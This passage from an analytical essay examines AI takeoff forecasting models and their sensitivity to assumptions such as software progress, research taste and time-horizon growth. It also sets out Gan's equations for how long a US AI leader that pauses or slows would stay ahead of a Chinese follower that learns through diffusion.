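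The evidence for this objection also has a large gap. The experiments used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and the LSTMs used less than 10^17, so conclusions about 10^23 FLOP depend on extending the trends by at least five orders of magnitude. The researchers acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the difference. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues tested equations in which the benefit of better software could change with scale and found the effect negligible, but they used scattered published results, which are poorly suited to detecting it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the case for scale-dependent progress as conclusive. The experiments are good evidence that such progress exists, but not of how much it contributes at the frontier.

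### Research on a fixed number of chips

AI researchers would also need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much researchers used to develop 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the innovations needed almost no compute. About half would have been possible with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips.

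These figures suggest that a developer with a modern data centre would not run out of ideas it had enough compute to test. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each innovation, so the totals leave out failed ideas and later tests at larger scales. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many improvements that looked good in small models but failed in large ones. Small experiments could also miss a design whose advantage appears only at scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the compute required also grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, a typical innovation in this group would need 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

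Davidson and Houlden account for limited compute, but in their equation more AI labour can partly make up for it, with no upper limit on the resulting speed-up. With their median values, multiplying research labour 900-fold on the same chips speeds up software progress about 15-fold. If experiments and labour are harder to substitute for each other, more AI researchers would eventually add almost nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an inconclusive attempt to measure this substitutability from AI companies' spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) similarly found the evidence for returns above 1 suggestive but highly uncertain.

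Ho has since become more sceptical. New methods could in principle bring large gains without larger training runs, but Ho suspects that they are hard to find, since human researchers would otherwise have found them already. That argument is weaker if AI systems are far more numerous or capable than today's researchers, a possibility Ho accepts. Ho thinks compute shortages make an explosion less likely but don't rule it out. If AI research is automated, Ho sees about a 15% chance of roughly five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

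Greenblatt's median forecast is six, even though Greenblatt assumes slower past progress than Ho does. The Redwood estimate is that effective compute grows about 15× a year, which implies software progress of only 3× to 4× a year if training compute grows 4× to 5×. The two forecasts differ mainly in their assumptions about how much progress AI researchers could make without more chips.

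## How do full takeoff models respond when their assumptions are varied?

A full takeoff model simulates AI progress from the present through the automation of AI research and beyond. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, so changing one input also changes others as the simulation runs. A faster rate of software progress can bring a forecast date forward by years or hardly move it, depending on which other inputs the forecaster adjusts to match.

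### Ways to test a model

The simplest test changes one input and leaves the others at their default values. The result is easy to interpret but may hold only near those defaults. With a fixed compute requirement, for example, a faster software rate saves more time on distant capabilities than on near ones. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Tom Davidson's takeoff model recommended averaging the effect of each input over the possible values of all the others. The reviewer also wanted tests of inputs in pairs, because two inputs can matter more together than separately.

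Forecasters can also look for the threshold at which a conclusion changes. For example, software progress accelerates when returns exceed 1. Even a rough estimate is useful if it is clearly above or below the threshold.

In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws every input at random from a range, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The forecaster can then rank the inputs by how strongly each correlates with the result. Such rankings help researchers decide which inputs to drop and where new data would reduce uncertainty most, two of the uses that *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists. But an input can rank highly just because the forecaster gave it a wide range, and an input with a single fixed value cannot appear in the ranking.

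All of these tests leave the model's equations unchanged. A forecaster can test the equations by replacing some of them and checking whether the results still hold, or by waiting and comparing the forecast with events.

Whichever test forecasters use, they have to decide whether to re-fit the other inputs. If they assume that software will start improving faster next year, the other inputs should usually stay the same, because the past hasn't changed. But if researchers discover that software has been improving faster than they thought for the last five years, the model needs re-fitting. Otherwise it would no longer match what AI could actually do in those years.

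### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, from 2023, works as follows:

1. It sets the training compute that AI would need to perform all cognitive tasks, mostly using Cotra's estimates based on the brain, and a smaller amount that AI would need for 20% of them. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned from it in 2020.
2. As effective compute grows from the smaller amount to the larger, AI takes over more tasks, both in the wider economy and in research on chips and software.
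3. This extra labour speeds up research, although each improvement takes more effort than the last.
4. Better software, better chips and rising investment supply more effective compute, which automates more tasks.

The reviewer thought the gap between the two amounts in the first step was probably the model's most important input. A smaller gap makes takeoff faster, but it also makes full automation arrive later. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* explains that this delay occurs because, if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a smaller gap means that AI becomes useful for research later and has less time to speed up that research.

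A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that full automation is eight orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and that effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks and by two a year after that.

| Gap, in orders of magnitude | What stays fixed | Takeoff starts | Full automation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
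| 2 | Requirement for full automation | Year 6 | Year 7 | 1 year |
| 2 | Requirement for 20% automation | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
| 8 | Requirement for full automation | Year 0 | Year 4 | 4 years |

Halving the gap between the effective compute required for 20% automation and for full automation delays full automation by a year if the forecaster fixes the requirement for full automation, as Davidson does, but brings it forward by a year if the forecaster fixes the 20% requirement. Fixing the 20% requirement makes more sense once AI can do about 20% of tasks, because the forecaster then knows how much effective compute that took but still has to guess the requirement for full automation.

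The reviewer suspected that Davidson's gap was too small. Davidson had based it partly on how much compute takes AI from weak to expert play within one field, such as Go. But the gap is the distance between the easiest and the hardest valuable tasks, and AI had already surpassed people at some tasks while remaining useless at others. The reviewer also objected to averaging several estimates that were really lower limits, since the gap must be at least as large as the highest of them. Language tasks alone suggested at least four orders of magnitude, and tasks that AI must learn by trial and error might add another four. In the simplified example, a gap of eight orders of magnitude doubles the length of takeoff but makes full automation arrive two years earlier.

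Some of the reviewer's other objections concerned the model's equations. An AI can partly make up for less training by using more compute when it answers. Davidson's model included this option but left it off by default, even though the results were very sensitive to it. The reviewer's own analysis suggested that extra compute at answer time could replace up to about three orders of magnitude of training compute.

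The model also multiplies hardware by software, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run, whatever its size. The reviewer pointed to experiments in which the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Extending that trend from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP adds a factor of about 150 that the model leaves out. If compute grows 4× and software improves 3× a year, a 150-fold gain equals about two years of progress, and three such inventions would equal about six. Like *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the objection depends on a long extrapolation from fairly small AI models.

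Delays in deploying AI are harder to represent. Davidson approximated them with a smaller gap, since companies that are slow to adopt partly capable AI will switch only when it is nearly complete. The reviewer agreed that delays and a smaller gap both shorten takeoff, but pointed out that growth can't keep accelerating without limit if every advance takes some minimum time to deploy. A model with a smaller gap and no delay can therefore produce runaway growth that the delay would have prevented.

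How much an assumption matters also depends on which result a forecaster looks at. Davidson reported both how long AI takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them and how long economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. In his model, if physical capital and technology stay the same, even unlimited cognitive labour raises economic output only about fourfold. An assumption about physical capital can therefore have a big effect on the growth measure and a much smaller one on the automation measure.

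With Davidson's settings, the model forecast AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks, in 2040. Compute and software have both since improved faster than he assumed. Updating the model to reflect this gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The update moves the date by about a decade because Davidson based the compute requirement on the brain rather than on the trend in AI's abilities.

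### GATE and the wider economy

Epoch AI's GATE also bases its compute requirement on the brain and models research as being automated task by task. With its median settings, it forecasts AGI in 2034. Unlike the AI Futures Project's models, it simulates how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress.

Faster software progress should bring the date forward in two ways. It increases effective compute directly, and it makes AI useful sooner, which grows the economy and so can support further progress. Varying the software rate while holding the path of compute fixed would miss the second effect.

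In GATE's software equation, as in Davidson's, improvements get harder to find as software gets better, so a higher starting rate mainly affects the early years. The assumption about how quickly ideas run out matters more for distant dates. Neither Davidson nor Epoch AI claims that these models accurately describe progress once AI research is fully automated, so they are a poor guide to the last stage of a takeoff.

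### When a stable date is an artefact

A forecast that barely moves when its inputs change isn't necessarily reliable, because the equations may have fixed the answer in advance. The best-known example comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. One of its supporting models forecast when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

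The model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability, which doubled after 4.5 months. In one version, given 40–45% of the weight, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. Those shrinking intervals add up to a finite total:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A computational physicist who writes as titotal pointed this out in a June 2025 critique. The next table shows how this affects a target of ten working years, or about 20,000 hours, excluding any speed-up from AI doing research.

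| Starting time horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Doublings shrink, first one still 4.5 months | Doublings shrink, re-fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6.1 years | 3.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 1 second | 9.8 years | 3.5 years | 9.9 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 19.5 years | 3.7 years | 162 years |

In the third column, dividing today's AI time horizon by 60 billion delays a superhuman coder by about eight months. The full simulation was more sensitive to the starting horizon because it also included versions in which each doubling doesn't take less time than the last. When one user cut the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds, the median forecast moved to 2035, but the most likely date stayed around 2026. The assumption that doublings get faster largely determined the early part of the forecast, which was the part that made *AI 2027* alarming.

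The AI Futures Project's December 2025 *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agreed that changing only the starting horizon gives this result, but argued against changing it in isolation. If doublings become easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI must be at an earlier point on the curve, where each doubling takes longer. The last column of the table makes this adjustment. An AI with a one-second horizon would then need more than 12 months for its first doubling, and the forecast depends strongly on the starting horizon.

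The reply is right about re-fitting, but it doesn't show that the curve itself is correct. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three parameters, and both matched about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gave a time horizon of a few months in the same year. Any forecast that depends on which curve is used therefore needs an argument for the curve's shape beyond its fit to the data.

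The project's main argument is that a superintelligent AI would outperform people at tasks of any length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, the time horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The project also argues that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills, which help more with a four-month task than with a four-minute one. Both arguments are reasons to expect this faster growth eventually, but they give much less indication of whether it will start before AI can replace programmers.

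Running the model backwards exposed a separate mistake. The model implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at only about 0.6 times its 2024 pace, but one of the modellers thought AI tools had sped up software progress by just 3–30% since 2022. A bug in the code had distorted its estimate of AI's contribution to research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. Fixing the bug moved the median date by nine months.

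This correction, along with others prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project described changes of this size as normal for a young field and concluded that it should have given more weight to faster-than-exponential growth.

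### The AI Futures Model

The project's next model, released in December 2025, has three stages. The first forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a developer's programmers. The second simulates how AI acquires research taste until it matches the best human researcher, and the third simulates how AI improves itself up to superintelligence.

With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the new model puts a superhuman coder in December 2031. The *AI 2027* model, with faster-than-exponential growth, had put it in January 2027. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the five years break down roughly as follows:

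| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Automation speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Compute and staff at the leading developer grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Software research needs compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly the growth of time horizons | 1 year |

Better modelling accounts for more of this than new evidence does. Part of the two-year item comes from correcting a logical error in the old model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely. But researchers would also use up the easier ideas sooner, so the gain would gradually fade unless AI's contribution kept growing.

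The project's sensitivity analysis shows that the new dates are far from rigid. Three inputs have the most influence on the arrival of an Automated Coder:

- how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last
- the current doubling time
- the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs

The time from there to superintelligence depends most on how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. Other inputs can also stretch this period from a median of about five years to more than six and a half, including the 2024 rate of software progress, the research taste of the first Automated Coder, the difference between a median researcher and the best, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research.

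The first input on the list, d, is the ratio between the orders of magnitude of effective compute needed for one doubling of the time horizon and those needed for the doubling before it. At d = 1, the time horizon grows exponentially with these orders of magnitude. Below 1, it grows faster than that, and the model's median is 0.92. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of 125 working years, which is close to Lifland's median. Reaching that from one hour takes about 18 doublings. At d = 1, the 18 doublings together need 18 times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the first one. At 0.92 they need 9.7 times as many, and at 0.85 they need 6.3 times as many.

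Thomas Kwa found in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that changing d can move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He considers the time horizon too poorly defined to give a reliable value for d. Lifland's own judgements also differ, since comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks suggested a value of 0.93 to him, while comparing weeks with years suggested 0.7.

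Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, ran the model with his own inputs but assumed exponential growth in time horizons, which moved the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. He wasn't sure the other inputs should stay the same, because an exponential trend would change what a long time horizon means and perhaps how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. If it needed a shorter one, lowering that requirement in the model would cancel part of the five-year delay.

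### Software progress compared with research taste

The rate of software progress is not one of the three inputs that most affect the date, because most of its effect cancels out when a forecast extrapolates the trend in time horizons. Research taste also matters little at this stage, because AI has not yet surpassed human researchers at it.

Both matter more during takeoff. In the model, improvements in research taste alone can keep progress accelerating if m is greater than β, where m is the number of times research taste doubles when effective compute doubles, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. This condition holds in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's inputs. In the median case, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last, which implies that m is about 0.79β.

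Research taste would therefore have to improve about 26% faster with effective compute for the median case to reach the threshold. Faster software progress could have the same effect by lowering β. If the median estimate of β assumed software progress of 3× a year, raising that rate to 4× would lower β enough to reach the threshold, provided nothing else changed. But re-fitting the model to the faster rate would lower m too, so if compute grew 4× a year, software progress would have to be about 5.8× a year to reach the threshold.

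At a software rate of 10× a year, each doubling would take 24% less time than the last without re-fitting, and 7% less with re-fitting. An error in the software rate can therefore change whether progress accelerates in the median case, but re-fitting makes the acceleration much weaker.

Researchers have many measurements of software progress, even if the measurements disagree. For research taste, the project relies on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures, and on a survey that asked about a dozen people how much the best researchers' choices are worth. Better evidence on research taste would probably improve the takeoff forecast more than another estimate of software progress would.

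In the AI Futures Model, simulations that reach a superhuman coder early also tend to have faster takeoffs, whereas in Davidson's model a smaller gap makes takeoff faster but AGI later. The AI Futures Model produces this pattern because some inputs strengthen automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives, and because the project deliberately linked how quickly AI improves at coding to how quickly it improves at research taste. Kokotajlo doubts that earlier timelines really go with faster takeoffs, because developers would have far more compute by the time a late takeoff began, which could make it extremely fast.

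Both forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgement. Lifland moves the median date for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. He also raises the probability of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. These adjustments are larger than the effects of many inputs in the sensitivity analysis.

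### A simpler model with the same kind of answer

Kwa built his model partly to see whether the forecast survives a change of structure. It has eight parameters instead of 33, doesn't use time horizons, and leaves out research taste. AI can approach but never reach full automation of AI research. Software efficiency, S, grows according to

dS/dt ∝ (L / (1 − f))^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, so the same staff achieve more. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help. The parameter v determines how quickly f rises with effective compute.

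In Kwa's simpler model, the median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032. This milestone differs from the Automated Coder but falls in the same period, and Kwa concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because his parameter values are educated guesses drawn partly from other forecasting models, so the two models could share the same errors.

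In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, β and v matter most, but neither would easily delay the result past 2036. Even at β = 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is 2034. Slow automation alone would push the date past 2036 only if effective compute had to grow more than 37-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. How credit is divided between labour and compute has little influence because both grow quickly.

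The ranking doesn't include the current rate of software progress, because Kwa set it at 5× a year and gave no range. Yet he names the measurement of software progress as one of the two main uncertainties behind timelines. Running his equations with other rates, and with the middle of each of his ranges for the rest, gives these approximate waits from January 2026 to 99% automation:

| Inputs re-fitted | Software at 3× a year | Software at 10× a year | Difference |
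|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 years | 6.6 years | 0.8 years |
| β | 8.3 years | 4.4 years | 3.9 years |
| β and v | 6.2 years | 6.1 years | 0.1 years |

When nothing is re-fitted, the starting rate matters little because β and the growth of research inputs soon bring software progress towards the same pace. The second row sets β so that the starting rate is steady given the current growth of those inputs. A faster starting rate then persists, and the dates are almost four years apart. The third row also sets v so that automation starts at the same pace per year in both cases, and the difference between the dates nearly disappears.

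A forecaster who reports only one of these rows could therefore describe the same model as either very sensitive to software progress or almost insensitive to it. The third row is right if all the inputs come from the same record of past progress. The second is right if the forecaster has separate evidence for v, such as repeated studies of how much work AI does inside a laboratory. Kwa hopes to get such evidence, which would make the model more sensitive to the software rate.

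### What happened in 2026

Kwa could not test his model on earlier years because AI did little AI research before 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, provided a first check. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research.

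That is faster than Kwa's model implies. With every input at the middle of its range, software progress in the model is slightly slower in October 2026 than in January. With every input at its most favourable value, software progress is 1.7 times as fast as in January, and effective compute grows 1.4 times as fast. Extra labour has strongly diminishing returns in the model. At the middle values, AI would have to make staff about 27 times as productive to double the pace of software progress through labour alone. Kwa assumed that AI made them 1.3 to 2 times as productive at the start of the year.

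Several things could explain the difference. Anthropic's compute may have grown faster than the 2.6× a year in Kwa's model. AI may already have improved the choice of experiments, an effect the model leaves out. Progress on well-specified tasks may also have outpaced progress on the messier work that makes up much of research, in which case the doubling overstates the change in overall ability. Outsiders can't easily tell these explanations apart, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

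The finding is also relevant to the largest change between the *AI 2027* model and its successor. In the old model, AI would make research about three times as fast by the halfway point, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, to a superhuman coder. The new model has much smaller gains before that milestone, which is partly why its dates are later. A doubling by October 2026 suggests that the project may have reduced those gains too much, although the figure comes from one company and doesn't directly measure research speed.

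A doubling of the pace of progress at Anthropic would not support the old model's assumption that such a gain lasts by itself. The newer models imply that if AI's contribution there levelled off, progress would gradually slow again as ideas became harder to find. If progress instead stayed twice as fast without further growth in AI's contribution or in compute, those models would have overestimated how quickly ideas become harder to find, and the takeoff they forecast would be too slow.

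## How long does a leader that pauses or slows stay ahead?

In Li Gan's model of a pause, a leader that stops with a six-month lead stays ahead for twelve months, because the follower has less left to learn as it catches up. Both figures are judgements, and the result depends on how diffusion works close to the frontier.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the stricter view that Chinese projects will pull ahead if American companies slow down by more than their lead (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, 2026). In Gan's model, the raw lead is the right limit on a pause only if the follower learns nothing from the leader.

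### Catch-up time after a halt

The speed of Gan's follower is a + δG, where a is the capability it gains each month from its own research, δ is the diffusion rate and G is the capability gap. In the simplest version, a stays constant. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the catch-up time follows in three steps:

1. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so dG/dt = −(a + δG).
2. The solution is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
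3. Setting G(t) to zero gives the catch-up time, T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

The ratio u is the follower's rate of progress from diffusion divided by its rate of progress from its own research, both measured when the leader halts. At u = 4, for example, diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress.

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, it was covering the gap at a speed of a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

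T / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

Without diffusion, a follower catches a halted leader in a time equal to its lag. Catching up takes 1.4 times the lag when diffusion supplies half of the follower's progress, 2 times at 80% and 3.2 times at 95%. A follower that has stayed four months behind would therefore catch up in 4.2 months if diffusion supplied 10% of its progress and its own research the rest, but in eight months if diffusion supplied 80%.

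Gan uses the formula in reverse, starting from a catch-up time of 12 months and working out how much the follower must have been learning from the leader:

| Raw lead | Catch-up time divided by raw lead | Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Diffusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 94% | 24% a month |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 80% | 13% a month |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 58% | 7% a month |

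A shorter lead implies more diffusion here only because the catch-up time is 12 months in every row. If diffusion instead supplied 80% of progress in each, the catch-up times would be 8, 12 and 16 months.

In Gan's full simulation, the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its models improve. That research then accounts for more of the catch-up, so a lower diffusion rate of 10.6% a month produces the same 12 months.

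### Where the six and twelve months come from

Both numbers come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of August 2026 proposals for slowing American AI development through regulation. It estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. The project gives no calculation for either figure. Gan uses the middle of the four-to-eight-month range and describes the targets as judgements.

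Gan's 18-month takeoff comes from the same proposals, which offer it only as an example. When Gan doubled it to 36 months and re-fitted the model, diffusion's share of the follower's initial progress barely changed, rising from 81% to 82%.

Measured lags are consistent with a lead of four to eight months, but nobody can observe the catch-up time until a leader stops. scaling01 estimated a time that looks similar, which is how long Chinese models will take to reach the score of Claude Mythos Preview, announced by Anthropic in April 2026. The Chinese trend reaches that score after 11 months, although the same trend lines put Chinese models only 6.1 months behind. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai give a little under nine months.

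This resembles Gan's doubling but has a different cause. In scaling01's estimate, American companies keep improving their models, so Chinese developers always have newer ones to learn from. In Gan's model, a follower that keeps pace with an advancing leader reaches the leader's present level in exactly the time of the raw lead. The wait is longer in scaling01's estimate partly because Chinese models have been improving more slowly than American ones on the index it uses.

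An estimate based on computing power is a better check. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026), the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, China should be about 13 months behind. IFP estimates that distillation recovers half of that gap. ChinaTalk thinks other ways of following, such as buying training data after its price has dropped, recover a little more, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the US at all.

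A follower on that unaided path would take 13 or 14 months to reach a halted leader's level. Real followers have already had help, so this is roughly an upper limit on the catch-up time.

The same compute figure also suggests that Gan's follower may be too weak. Its own research is as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, but a sixteenth of the leader's compute is about 6%. If quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, as Gan assumes, a follower with a sixteenth of the compute that still starts six months behind would catch up in a little over nine months.

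Measuring diffusion's share directly would be more useful than either check. *America First* (mtslive, 2026) points out that slowing American models might also slow Chinese ones if Chinese progress depends on them. The measurements it lists as still needed include the proportion of each non-American release that derives from the public capabilities of American models.

### Why less diffusion can lengthen or shorten the wait

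Gan tested several changes to the follower, starting from the moment the leader halts:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 months |
| Half the growth in research capacity | 13.3 months |
| Own research a quarter slower | 13.5 months |
| Half the diffusion rate | 14.9 months |

Halving diffusion delays catch-up by less than three months because the follower's own research keeps growing and accounts for most of its progress at the end. Even if diffusion stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about 20 months under Gan's equation.

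In the simple version, for small changes, slowing the follower's own research by 1% adds 1% of the raw lead to the catch-up time, while slowing diffusion by 1% adds 1% of the difference between the catch-up time and the raw lead. With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, slowing either by 10% adds about 0.6 months. With an eight-month lead and the same catch-up time, slowing the follower's own research would add twice as much time as slowing diffusion by the same percentage.

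Another of Gan's comparisons seems to contradict this. It keeps the follower six months behind and moving at the same initial speed, and varies how much of that speed comes from diffusion:

| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months |

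Less diffusion now means the follower catches up sooner after the leader halts, because the follower makes up for it with more research of its own, which doesn't fade as the gap closes the way diffusion does. Cutting diffusion when the leader halts slows the follower, because its own research stays the same.

The first comparison describes a policy, while the second describes a discovery about a follower whose lag and speed are already known. Making Chinese developers distil less would give a paused American leader more time. But if they turned out to have been distilling less than people thought, the leader would have less time, because they must have made more of their progress themselves. Takeoff models need re-fitting for the same reason when forecasters revise their view of past software progress.

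A policy that starts well before the halt has a larger effect, because the lead grows. While both sides are moving, the gap settles at the size where the follower's speed, a + δG, equals the leader's. In the simple version, halving δ doubles that gap. If the leader's pace and the follower's own research stay the same, the lead eventually rises from six months to 12, and the catch-up time from 12 months to 24. The lead grows slowly, reaching about nine months after one year and 11 after two.

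Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* is more optimistic, arguing that the US and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in chip export controls and stopping distillation. Halving diffusion would eventually bring the lead to 12 months, but a lead near 24 months would require a much larger cut in diffusion or a slowdown in the follower's own research.

Nobody knows how far existing defences have reduced diffusion. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. The effect on δ is probably smaller, because followers also learn from published research, hiring and cheaper training data. Distillers can also still see some useful outputs, including the actions a model takes when it writes and tests code.

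### Growing compute during a mutual pause

If leader and follower both pause, the capability gap stays the same, but the time needed to close it does not. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year at a given level of capability. A follower that secretly resumes work therefore catches the halted leader faster the later it starts:

| Time since the mutual pause began | Follower's catch-up time if it resumes then |
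|---|---|
| Start | 12.0 months |
| 6 months | 10.3 months |
| 12 months | 8.6 months |
| 18 months | 7.1 months |
| 24 months | 5.7 months |

The follower's own research is four times as fast after two years, but the catch-up time only halves because diffusion has not sped up. For a follower that relies entirely on its own research, the time falls from 6.0 months to 1.7. With a 36-month takeoff, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.8, almost the same as in the main case.

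Countries planning a long pause could therefore make a serious mistake by looking only at the gap between their AI models. If they took ten months to detect and respond to a breach, that would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later. If an agreement also stopped research compute from growing, the catch-up time in Gan's model would not fall below its initial length.

A leader that pauses may lose its lead only temporarily. Gan considers a leader that waits for three years while the follower resumes work at once. The follower passes the leader after 12 months, but the leader reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. By the time the leader restarts, its compute has grown 64-fold, so it completes the whole takeoff in under four months. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to learn from, and at any level of capability its research is 13% as fast as the leader's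 at full speed.

This recovery assumes that the follower does not use its temporary lead to stop the leader from restarting or to limit the leader's compute. The follower's two years ahead could matter a great deal if the AI it has by then brings a military or economic advantage.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that keeps moving can delay progress for much longer than one that pauses. If it advances at a steady pace ν, the gap G changes at a rate of ν − a − δG and approaches (ν − a)/δ.

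If ν is at least as large as a, the gap never reaches zero. The leader therefore keeps its lead as long as its pace doesn't drop below what the follower could manage through research alone. If ν is smaller than a, the follower draws level after

ln(1 + δG₀/(a − ν)) / δ months,

unless the leader reaches its final goal first. At ν = 0, this is the formula for a complete halt.

With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, the follower's own research moves at about a fifth of the leader's original pace. The next table shows the effect of different slowdowns in the simple version of the model. The last column shows how long the leader would stay ahead if it stopped completely once the gap had settled.

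| Leader's pace, relative to before | Gap once it settles, relative to before | Catch-up time if the leader then halts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 12.0 months |
| 75% | 69% | 9.8 months |
| 50% | 37% | 6.8 months |
| 25% | 6% | 1.6 months |
| 10% | None: the follower overtakes after 16 months | – |

A leader that halves its pace never loses its lead, but if it later had to stop, it would stay ahead for just over half as long as if it hadn't slowed.

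When the follower's compute is growing, no fixed pace keeps the leader ahead forever. But the leader's compute grows too, so Gan also states the condition as a share of compute. If the follower catches up, the two developers' models help equally with research, and only their research capacity matters. To stay ahead, the leader needs at least 13% of its full-speed research capacity. Since capacity rises with the square root of compute, that takes only 1.7% of the compute it normally spends on capability research. Capability research gets half of the leader's compute, so the minimum is about 0.86% of the total.

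Applying Gan's equations to several shares gives these results:

| Leader's compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Shortest catch-up time during takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (full speed) | 18 months | 9.9 months |
| 5% | 33 months | 4.5 months |
| 2.5% | 38 months | 2.9 months |
| 0.85% | 47 months | 0 months |

At 0.5%, the follower overtakes after about 20 months. At 0.85%, the follower draws level just as the leader finishes.

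*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, treats the one-year catch-up time as a deadline, so the leader must reach every milestone no more than 12 months late. That limit suits a complete halt but is stricter than necessary for a slowdown. For example, at a research share of 5%, the leader completes its takeoff 15 months late without losing its lead.

The very low minimum share depends on research speed scaling with the square root of compute. If research speed were proportional to compute, the same 13% of research capacity would take 6.6% of the leader's total compute. ChinaTalk argues less precisely that American developers could give up much of their compute and lose less ground than people might expect, because each further gain in capability needs several times more compute.

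The timing of the slowdown also matters. Gan tested a rule that limits the monthly risk of a catastrophe, which slows the leader most towards the end of takeoff, when its models are most dangerous. The leader stays ahead, but at one point the follower is only 1.5 months from catching up. Under a rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research, the follower gets within 3.9 months of catching up. Cutting the research share to 5% throughout leaves the leader a little more time, because it spreads the delay more evenly.

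### If diffusion works differently

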